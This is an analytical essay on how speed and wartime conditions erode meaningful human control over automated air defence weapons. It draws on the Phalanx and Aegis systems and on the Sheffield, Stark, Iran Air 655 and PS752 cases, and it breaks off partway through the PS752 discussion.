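# How wartime pressure has eroded human control over automated weapons

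## What human control over a weapon requires

Automated weapons detect, classify or attack targets with little or no human action. Air defence systems are the most familiar kind. A radar finds an incoming aircraft or missile, a computer works out what it is and where it is heading, and a launcher or gun fires at it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Loitering munitions, a newer kind, are expendable uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. At least 15 militaries have them, according to Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. Governments that field these weapons tend to promise that people will stay in charge of them. In 2013, a British spokesperson said that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

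Such promises are hard to check, because a crew can hold a formal veto over a weapon and still not control what it does. Hawley (2017) described this problem in *Patriot Wars*, after more than 35 years as a psychologist working on US Army air defences, chiefly the Patriot missile system. When the Patriot ran automatically, its operators could stop an engagement (the firing of a weapon at a particular target). But the software gave them few "decision leverage points", places where they could influence how it reached a decision.

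### The stages of an engagement

An air defence engagement has seven steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and, on some systems, abort. The whole sequence can take seconds, and a person has more chance to intervene at some steps than at others.

Detection begins with a radar echo. The computer estimates the object's speed and course and links successive echoes into a track, which the system uses to follow and display the object. Because a track is calculated, it can carry the wrong label, and radar interference can produce one where the sky is empty. The crew mostly watches at this stage. It influences detection through earlier choices, such as where to put the radar and which other radars to connect it to.

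To classify an object, the software compares its speed and flight path with stored criteria and labels it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification determines whose it is. Many systems send a coded radio challenge, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly jet's IFF equipment can fail. Many systems also check the object's track against zones based on known civilian and friendly flight paths. People can add the most during identification. In Hawley's diagram of the Patriot's decision cycle, operators at this point "apply outside information and context". They can telephone a neighbouring unit, or notice that a supposed missile has just climbed away from a civil airport.

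The decision to fire depends on whether the track is hostile and whether the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against what a force may fire, permit an attack. The person at the console may have to ask a headquarters that holds engagement authority, the right to order an engagement. If several threats arrive together, the computer also ranks them, using priorities that somebody programmed beforehand. Then the weapon fires, either because a person authorised it or because nobody stopped it. A Patriot crew can still abort the missile in flight.

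Errors made early in this sequence carry into the later steps. Someone who first gets involved at the firing step sees a track that has already been identified. If it has been identified as an incoming ballistic missile, that person may reasonably decide to fire even when there is no missile.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is US Air Force officer John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a weapon fires only if a person authorises that engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With humans out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human involvement. A weapon can work in more than one of these ways. For example, a Patriot crew can choose a semi-automatic mode that requires authorisation or an automatic mode that does not.

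Bode and Watts adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and their labels differ from the definitions above at one point.

| What the person does | Label in Bode and Watts | Label by who must act before the weapon fires |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack | In the loop | In the loop |
| Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | In the loop | In the loop |
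| Approves a target that a program has selected | On the loop | In the loop |
| Has a limited time to veto a target that a program has selected | On the loop | On the loop |
| Takes no part | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

They class required approval as "on the loop" because, they argue, it can amount to a timed veto when an air defence system runs at machine speed. The operator must press a button to fire rather than to prevent firing, but has no more chance to think. This seems to describe practice accurately. The test of who must act is still useful because anyone can check it against the weapon's design, but it does not measure how well a person can use the controls.

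The Pentagon uses its own terms for weapons with different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "semi-autonomous" weapons roughly to a human in the loop and "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons most closely to a human on it. The governing US Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by whether the operator or the weapon chooses the target. A weapon that steers itself to a particular formation of enemy tanks picked out by an operator is semi-autonomous, while one that is given only a model of tank and looks for examples is autonomous.

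Officials do not always keep to these distinctions. In mid-2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". It even exempts some of these weapons from the senior review that others must pass, namely supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack. The official can only have meant something looser by "in the loop", perhaps that a person switched the weapon on and is responsible for it.

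### Automation and autonomy

Bode and Watts distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" functions, but concede that the line between them is hard to maintain in practice. An automated function runs through a fixed sequence of programmed steps, while an autonomous function chooses among several courses of action according to what its sensors report. By this standard, even a machine as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous. Hawley instead defines automation as any device that takes over human observation, information processing, decision making or effort, and autonomy as the far end of that scale, where people can neither guide the system nor intervene.

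Governments also have an interest in how "autonomous" is defined. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that no existing or foreseeable weapon has this capability, so the definition makes debate about weapons already in service look premature. They find the American definition too broad because it covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, along with the Harpy NG, a loitering munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, and arguably even landmines. They still prefer it as a starting point because it focuses on the functions that matter, selecting and attacking targets.

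Whether a weapon is called automated or autonomous makes little difference to its crew. Bode and Watts found that automated and autonomous functions cause operators the same kinds of trouble, because both make the system more complex. The crew is affected more by which steps of the engagement the machine performs and what they must still know and do themselves.

### Two phrases for the human role

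Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on UK policy. Its later papers argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Bode and Watts quote a 2016 paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes for Article 36, which holds that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The paper adds that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

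Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the phrase's quick adoption by diplomats partly to its plainness and partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which let states that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was discuss what people ought to do with one. States did not agree on what the phrase meant, however, and four years later Bode still judged it unclear what quality of control the principle requires.

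Much of the disagreement is about where control should lie. Bode and Watts distinguish three forms of control: limits built into the weapon, such as the types of target it can attack; limits on where and for how long a force uses it; and what the operator can do at the moment of attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged in 2020 that Iron Dome and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, seem to stay within meaningful human control. Its reasons were that both work within tight parameters, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts argue that tight parameters should not outweigh the role of the person who has to judge a particular target. Their case studies are of air defence crews who shot down the wrong aircraft even though they had an override.

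The American wording is slightly older. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), issued that November, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. The 2023 version kept the phrase but left it out of its glossary, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a missed opportunity to clear up an old ambiguity. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive, which Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned in a letter to the defence secretary.

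"Meaningful" implies a minimum level of human involvement, while "appropriate" sets no minimum, because what is appropriate can change with the weapon and the mission. Judgement is also easier than control to exercise in advance. A commander who releases a weapon into an area in the morning has exercised judgement about whatever it attacks in the afternoon. The American sentence is also an instruction to designers. They must build a weapon that allows judgement, but nothing in the sentence requires that a tired crew has the chance to use it.

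The looser wording has some justification, since a warship under missile attack and a drone over a town call for different arrangements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. The Department of Defense also requires realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request more input. But none of these requirements specifies how much a person must know, or how much time they must have, before the weapon fires.

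### A yardstick with five parts

A crew has meaningful human control over an engagement when its members have:

- an understanding of how the system works, including where it tends to go wrong;
- knowledge of the situation around the target;
- the ability to question what the system reports;
- time to decide;
- the means to stop the attack.

Most of these requirements come from Bode and Watts, who name three prerequisites: a functional understanding of the targeting system and its known weaknesses, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of over-trusting them. They add that operators should of course be able to abort the use of force. They do not list time to decide, although their argument depends on it throughout. They attribute the loss of "deliberative control" partly to the speed of the systems, and in their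 catalogue of 28 air defence systems they use response time as a rough index of how much control remains. Bode's later paper treats speed as a separate challenge and notes that operators often have only a couple of seconds. Time should therefore be a separate requirement, because a well-trained crew that understands the situation can still have too little of it.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* covers the same conditions by listing ways control can fail. The controller may not understand the weapon, may not know enough about its surroundings, or may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

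The crew with a veto meets only one of these five conditions, a means to stop the attack. Without the other four, the crew has no good grounds for using the veto.

There is probably no single answer to how much of each condition is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a uniform level of control for all weapons. They would make a high level the default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, provided that people can still act as a "fail-safe" when the machine gets something wrong. The conditions are better for tracking how control changes in one weapon or unit than for deciding whether that control is sufficient.

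### What counts as erosion

Human control over a weapon erodes when people lose the knowledge, time, authority or means they need to decide on an attack or stop it, whether or not the formal rules change.

A hypothetical crew guards a port under a rule that the duty officer must authorise every launch. At the start of the war, enemy aircraft fly in high, and the officer has two minutes to decide, a live feed of civilian flights and a telephone line to the next radar along the coast. Six months later, the attackers send missiles low over the water, which leaves twelve seconds. Jamming has cut the feed. The officer who knew which tracks the computer tends to mislabel has moved to another unit, and the replacement has had three weeks of training. The rule is unchanged, and the new officer is still formally in the loop and authorises every launch. But the authorisation is worth less, because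 the new officer has far less time, much less information about the situation and a weaker understanding of the system.

A mistake does not by itself show that human control has eroded. If the first officer, with two minutes and a working feed, had misread the evidence and fired on a friendly aircraft, the officer would have made a bad decision while still in control. A clean record is also only weak evidence of control, because a crew that approves every recommendation without reading it will appear faultless as long as the computer is right.

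New automation does not by itself erode human control. Bode and Watts give the example of the Mark 14 gunsight, which the US Navy introduced during the Second World War. It corrected automatically for the distance an aircraft would travel before the shells arrived, but the gunner still chose the target, followed it by eye and decided when to fire. Handing over the firing decision is a bigger step, and whether that always means losing control is disputed.

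## How faster attacks moved firing decisions into machines

Anti-aircraft crews stopped aiming by hand long before they gave up the decision to fire. In the summer of 1944 Germany launched thousands of V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet that flew straight and level at about 170 metres per second, then dived. A shell might take ten seconds to reach it, and in that time the bomb moved 1.7 kilometres, so the gunners had to aim far ahead of it.

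The British batteries solved this with largely American equipment. Once an operator had locked a radar onto a flying bomb, the radar tracked it automatically and sent its position to a gun director, an electrical computer that calculated where the shell would meet the bomb and aimed the guns there. Each shell carried a proximity fuze, a tiny radio set that detonated it close to the target, so nobody had to estimate the flight time and set a timer. In their first week on the coast, the guns shot down about 17 per cent of the flying bombs that entered their belt. In the last week of August, they shot down about 74 per cent. Practice and extra guns account for some of that rise.

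People still picked the target and gave the order to fire. Commanders had made that decision easier by keeping British fighters out of the coastal belt, so almost anything crossing it at the height and speed of a flying bomb was one.

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) extended automation from aiming weapons to tracking air traffic over a wide area. The US Air Force opened the first SAGE centre in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radars sent data over telephone lines to a huge computer, which combined the echoes into tracks. Operators compared the tracks with filed flight plans, and an officer assigned a fighter or an anti-aircraft missile to any aircraft that looked hostile. The computer then calculated an interception course and could send it directly to the fighter's autopilot.

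The staff of a SAGE centre had time for all this, because a jet bomber flying at 250 metres per second needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, which is long enough to send a pilot to look at it. But a computer assembled the tracks they judged, and they depended on it for most of what they knew.

Ships were the first to run short of time to respond to attacks. After Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-built missiles in October 1967, navies began to look for a defence that could react within seconds. The US Navy's answers included Phalanx, a gun that entered service in 1980, and Aegis, a combat system that first went to sea in 1983. Officers can set both to fire without human approval.

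### How Phalanx and Aegis fire automatically

Phalanx is a ship's last defence. It fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. The gun has its own radars and computer, and in automatic mode it works through a fixed cycle:

1. A search radar sweeps the area around the ship for moving objects.
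2. The computer measures each object's distance, speed and course. It treats the object as a threat if it is approaching, is travelling between a minimum and a maximum speed, and could still manoeuvre to hit the ship.
3. A second radar follows the most urgent threat, and the gun turns towards it.
4. The gun fires when the object comes into range.
5. The radar measures the path of the bullets as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim until the two meet. Firing stops when the target breaks up or no longer counts as a threat.

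The test at the second step does not include identification friend or foe (IFF). Phalanx classifies an object by how it moves, so a friendly aircraft that flies fast and low towards the ship can meet the test. Operators can adjust the speed limits within a range the designers fixed.

Phalanx also has a manual mode, which is actually semi-automatic because the system finds and follows the target but waits for an operator to authorise the shot. In stand-by mode, the gun cannot fire. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that Phalanx's automatic mode can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision.

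Aegis protects a whole group of ships and gives officers finer control over when and how it responds. It connects a radar that can follow more than a hundred objects to computers and long-range missiles. The ship's officers write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, and each rule pairs a condition with an action. The condition can combine an object's sector, distance, height, speed and response to an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge. The action may be to label the object, alert an operator, recommend an engagement, or fire.

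A captain could, for example, set a rule that lets Aegis fire by itself at anything that comes in low from the west at more than 250 metres per second, and keep every other engagement semi-automatic. A rule has no effect until somebody activates it, and a separate switch blocks all launches. The captain approves the rules and decides when they apply, but the officer on watch may have to activate them on the captain's behalf, possibly in response to a track that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

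### What is left of ninety seconds

The case for automatic firing rests largely on a calculation of warning time. A radar cannot detect a low object beyond the horizon, which is farther away when the radar or the object is higher. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height), which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the air. If an Exocet, a French sea-skimming anti-ship missile, is flying 3 metres above the water, a radar at a height of 26 metres would first detect it at about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in 93 seconds.

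Only part of the 93 seconds is available for deciding whether to fire. The delays below are illustrative round numbers, because real delays vary with the equipment and navies rarely publish them.

| What uses up the time | Seconds used | Seconds left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The missile crosses the radar horizon | 0 | 93 |
| The radar sweeps past three or four times and forms a track | 15 | 78 |
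| Computer and crew classify and identify the track | 10 | 68 |
| The launcher prepares to fire | 5 | 63 |
| The interceptor flies out 3 km at 600 metres per second | 5 | 58 |
| The missile crosses the last 3 km, too close for a safe interception | 10 | 48 |

Forty-eight seconds is enough for an alert officer to look at a track, ask one question and give an order. Under less favourable assumptions, the time shrinks quickly. If the crew wants time to see whether the first interceptor missed and fire another, the officer must make the first decision within about 25 seconds. If waves hide the missile until it is 15 kilometres away, the officer has five seconds to decide on a single shot. If the missile is instead twice as fast, the officer has about seven. If several missiles arrive at once, the officer must divide the available time among them.

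Phalanx leaves even less time because it works at short range. A missile at 300 metres per second crosses its last mile in a little over five seconds. An operator who waited until then to decide whether to fire would probably be too late, so somebody has to make that decision earlier, when choosing the system's mode.

A ballistic missile gives a battery on land a similar problem at greater distances. If the battery's radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, closing at 1,500 metres per second, the missile will arrive in 67 seconds. A modern radar that steers its beam electronically might need only 10 seconds to track and classify it, and the launcher another five. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second needs 20 seconds to meet the missile 20 kilometres out, which is 13 seconds before the missile would arrive. That leaves 19 seconds to decide whether to fire, and little chance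 of a second attempt. The US Army faced this problem with Safeguard, its anti-missile system of the 1970s, and later with Patriot.

Senior officers still cite speed as a reason for less direct human control. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, told US senators that some systems should move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop" so that decisions could keep up with "the speed of relevance". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes his testimony as an example of how loosely officials use the phrase.

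The arithmetic is correct, but the time available depends on when defenders first detect the attack, and they can often arrange to detect it sooner. An aircraft's radar can detect threats beyond the horizon that limits a ship's radar. A satellite can report a ballistic missile's launch minutes before a battery detects the missile. Slower weapons also leave more time. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second needs more than nine minutes to cover 28 kilometres, so drone interceptors are automated for other reasons too, including jamming.

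### HMS *Sheffield*

The British destroyer *Sheffield* was on radar picket duty for the fleet off the Falkland Islands on 4 May 1982 when an Argentine aircraft hit it with an Exocet missile, killing twenty people. Fires filled the middle of the ship with smoke, and after nearly four hours the captain ordered the crew to abandon it.

The navy held a board of inquiry, but its findings did not become public until a minister released them in November 2006 (MercoPress, *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public*, 2006). The board believed that "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack" if the crew had quickly taken all the right steps. The UK Defence Journal lists some of the reasons they did not. Neither the captain, a submariner, nor his second-in-command, a helicopter pilot, had experience of air defence in this class of ship, and neither was in the operations room. The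 officer responsible for air defence had gone to the wardroom for coffee. The ship had no Phalanx as a backup because the Royal Navy did not yet own any.

Britain bought Phalanx guns within months. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, that the aircraft carrier *Illustrious* had Phalanx by November and that *Invincible* would follow shortly. The Ministry of Defence's *The Falklands Campaign* (1982), the government's account of the war's lessons, called the gun an interim measure to protect Britain's most valuable ships.

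The same document also recommended other remedies. It described the lack of airborne early warning as one of the task force's greatest handicaps, because low-flying aircraft could get close enough to launch before anyone saw them. The navy put search radars on two helicopters to partly make up for this. The ministry also wanted training equipment on every ship and more realistic practice targets. It reported that the fleet had successfully used chaff, clouds of metallic strips that mislead a missile's radar. Each of these measures would have given a crew in *Sheffield*'s position more time or a better chance of using it, while people still decided when to fire.

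### USS *Stark*

The crew of the American frigate *Stark* had far more warning than the time budget allows for, and they still did not fire. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in partly redacted form under freedom of information law, reconstructed the evening of 17 May 1987 almost minute by minute. *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An American radar plane was tracking an Iraqi Mirage fighter and passing on its position. At about 20:15 *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped at the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship's weapons, and told the tactical action officer to watch the Mirage closely.

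*Stark*'s own radar detected the Mirage at 20:58. Five minutes later an operator asked permission to send it a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer replied, "No, wait". He and others on watch assumed the aircraft would fly past. At 21:05 it turned towards the ship from about 60 kilometres away, and nobody in the room noticed. The pilot fired one Exocet missile at 21:07 and another about a minute later. The forward lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for a surface vessel.

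The tactical action officer noticed the turn at about the time of the first launch. From then on the ship was short of time, and it spent much of what remained getting its defences ready:

- Phalanx was in stand-by and stayed there. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50 without telling the tactical action officer.
- The weapons control officer's post was vacant. The officer who went to fill it first had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, to get out of the chair.
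- The chaff launchers were unarmed. A crew member had to go up on deck to arm them, which took about 45 seconds.
- The radar that guides the ship's guns and missiles locked on to the aircraft about five seconds before the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), and never locked on to an Exocet.

The first missile struck at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. Thirty-seven sailors died, and *Stark* had not fired a shot or launched any chaff.

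The times are consistent with the calculation. The U.S. Naval Institute, whose magazine *Proceedings* analysed the attack a year later, says the first missile was launched 22.5 nautical miles from the ship. At 300 metres per second, a missile would take about two minutes and 20 seconds to cover that distance. It would have been above the horizon of a radar like the one in the example for roughly the last 90 seconds, and arming the chaff launchers alone took half that time.

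The *Proceedings* article argues that the tactical action officer should have put Phalanx on automatic as soon as the Mirage turned towards the ship, and that the gun might then have stopped both missiles if *Stark* had also turned its side to them. The turn mattered because the missiles came in from ahead and to the left, near the edge of the arc that Phalanx could cover, but *Stark* held its course. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its routine tests, and the crew had neither fired nor calibrated it since 22 March, although the article found no evidence that it was out of action. Automatic mode would have improved *Stark*'s chances, but nobody can now establish by how much.

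It also would not have removed the need for judgement, since somebody had to notice the turn before changing the setting. Only leaving the gun on automatic all the time would have done that. Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he did not do so because Phalanx might then shoot at low-flying aircraft that meant no harm. He had reason to worry, because Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day and Iraq had flown 330 attack missions against shipping in the previous nine months. Almost all of those aircraft ignored the US Navy, and an automatic gun might have fired on any that came too close.

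Another American crew had handled a similar approach without handing the firing decision to a machine. Three days before the attack, a Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer *Coontz*. The crew asked it by radio to identify itself and, while waiting for an answer, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. This shows that a crew could complete most of the slow steps before a missile was in the air, but not that *Coontz* would have survived an Exocet, since the pilot never turned towards the ship.

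The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his tactical action officer, and both left the service, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported. Other captains could conclude that waiting to fire might end their careers. Fourteen months after the attack on the *Stark*, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the same gulf. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited the *Stark* as part of the background in the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

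The attacks on *Sheffield* and *Stark* strengthened the argument for automatic modes, which do not depend on crew members being at their posts or recognizing an approaching jet as a threat. The attacks are weaker evidence that people are too slow to decide. Both crews lost most of their time before the final minute because posts were empty, equipment was not ready and they believed no attack was coming. *Stark* had an alarm for incoming missiles, but the *Proceedings* article reports that an operator had switched it off because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals.

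### What the crew still controls

A crew that puts a weapon in automatic mode no longer decides on individual targets, but it still decides when the mode is on, in which sector the weapon may fire and what kinds of objects it may fire at.

Timing is the simplest of these controls. A captain can keep a gun in manual while friendly helicopters are landing and switch it to automatic when an attack seems close. The less time the gun spends in automatic, the fewer harmless aircraft will come near it during that time. But switching too late is useless. *Stark*'s crew tried to ready other equipment in the last two minutes, and none of it helped.

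Limiting automatic fire to one sector works like the coastal gun belt of 1944. If friendly aircraft have orders to stay out of a strip of sky to the west, a ship can allow automatic fire there and require authorisation everywhere else. This protects friendly aircraft only if they stay out of the strip. A pilot who is short of fuel or has lost radio contact may cut across it, and the ship's system will treat that aircraft like any other track.

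The choice of target type matters most where a system can tell types apart. Aegis can restrict automatic fire to tracks that are low, fast and do not respond to an identification challenge, which excludes most airliners as long as the tracks are correct. Phalanx uses a cruder filter based on movement alone, but its short range limits the danger to other aircraft. On either system, a narrower rule protects friendly aircraft better but catches fewer unexpected missiles.

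A captain can make all these choices carefully and may have hours to study charts, flight schedules and intelligence reports, while an operator facing a missile has seconds. But the captain does not know which particular object will eventually set the weapon off. DiNapoli argues that whether such a person counts as "in the loop" depends on how much of the process the loop includes. He compares a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the process includes switching it on and steering, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and distance.

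The crew also keeps the power to stop the weapon. Bode and Watts describe the roles that automation has left to air defence operators as "minimal but impossibly complex", and the Phalanx operator's role is an example. For long stretches the operator only watches. Then an object crosses the last mile in five seconds, and if it is a friendly aircraft, the operator has to recognise it and press the hold-fire button in that time.

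## How crews who held the firing decision shot down airliners

Crews have also shot down harmless aircraft when a person, rather than an automatic mode, decided to fire. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 aboard. Both crews thought they were under attack, misidentified the aircraft, and had very little time to correct the mistake.

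### Iran Air 655, minute by minute

*Vincennes* carried the Aegis system, which can fire without human approval, but on 3 July 1988 Captain Will Rogers made the firing decision himself. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed that decision from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and crew testimony. The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed his report that August.

Iranian patrol boats had fired at a helicopter from *Vincennes* near the Strait of Hormuz, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the ship and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on two groups of boats. Four minutes later Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The flight was 27 minutes late and heading towards the ships.

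| Time | What Aegis recorded (distances in nautical miles) | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders require for every track from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing | An operator reports a military identification code and a possible F-14 fighter. Another tags the track "F-14" on the large screens |
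| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The officer running air defence tells the task force commander that he intends to fire at 20 miles. Another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 9,000 to 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers holds fire. Radio warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | A petty officer starts calling out updates, and soon reports that the aircraft is descending |
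| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, climbing at 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |

The first missile hit at 06:54:43, when the airliner was eight miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet. It had climbed steadily since take-off and stayed inside its air corridor. The crew nevertheless reported shooting down an F-14, and wrote that afternoon that it had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, published after Fogarty's findings came out.

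The false identification probably began with a setting on the IFF equipment. Airliners and military aircraft both answer IFF challenges in a format called Mode III, and Iran Air 655 did so throughout. Mode II is military, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used the Mode II code 1100. The operator who reported that code had selected the airliner on his display as it took off. But his equipment picked up replies from a fixed area that he had to move by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way that morning, so he may have picked up a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Aegis never linked a Mode II reply to the airliner's track.

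The altitude error is harder to explain. The petty officer who reported the descent had a console showing that the aircraft was climbing. Three other people supported his report, though perhaps only because they had heard it. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have mistaken the range, which was falling, for the altitude, or called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes.

### Expecting an attack

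The crew had reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown from there every day since. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas in April, when American and Iranian ships fought in these waters. After the attack on the *Stark*, commanders had received revised rules of engagement which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

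Their daily work also gave them reason to expect military aircraft. In the month before, American ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. Anyone who judged the traffic by these challenges would have badly underestimated how much of it was civilian.

Once the track was labelled "F-14", ambiguous facts seemed to confirm it. The pilot did not respond to repeated warnings, but he was probably busy with air traffic control, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The airliner was three or four miles off the centre of its corridor, which Rogers thought unusual, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. The ship detected no fighter radar, but the crew reasoned that an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

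Stress made all this harder to sort out. One of the ship's guns jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. The officer who had to authorise the launch kept pressing the wrong buttons, while a colleague waiting for that authorisation pressed his own button more than twenty times.

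A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised Fogarty on why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story rejects data that conflict with it and misperceives other data to fit it. The explanation is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody could test it on the crew under the same conditions.

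The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, offers a rough comparison. Two members of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner, and an observer remembered growing excitement and shouting about a commercial flight. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat to his ship and turned his attention to another track. However, *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so its captain faced less danger than Rogers if he wrongly judged the aircraft harmless.

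Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained an assumed enemy, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way until somebody proved it harmless, which Crowe wrote never happened.

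Crowe meant this to defend Rogers, but it is also the more worrying account. A calm crew reading accurate displays would have seen a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker could imitate the code and might well fly in an air corridor. By that standard, an airliner heading for a warship in battle is safe only if it answers the radio or turns away.

### Flight PS752

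At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It then prepared for a counter-attack but kept Tehran's international airport open. The Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army, had placed a Tor-M1 near the airport. The Tor is a vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles.

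The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) sets out the sequence, largely from Iran's own final report. Times are local:

- **04:54** The crew moves the Tor 100 metres and, according to Iran, fails to realign it with north.
- **05:55** Air traffic controllers clear flight PS752 to start its engines, after checking with the military.
- **06:12** The airliner takes off for Kyiv.
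- **06:13:56** The Tor's operator detects it and begins to classify it as a threat.
- **06:14:19** He tries to report it to a coordination centre, but the message does not get through.
- **06:14:39** Having heard nothing back, he fires.
- **06:15:09** He fires a second missile.
- **06:18:23** The aircraft hits the ground.

The alignment error rotated the operator's picture by 105 degrees, or 107 according to an earlier Iranian report that Janes covered. An aircraft to the southeast, at a bearing of about 135 degrees, would appear at about 240 degrees, in the southwest. The airport was to the southeast, and Iraq, where an American strike might come from, was to the southwest. So a departing airliner seemed to be flying in from the direction of the expected attack.

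The misalignment explains the error in direction but not the rest of the mistake. Missile experts told the Canadian team that a misaligned Tor should still correctly show an object's speed and whether it is climbing. A climbing airliner should look different from an incoming cruise missile, although the team did not know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude.

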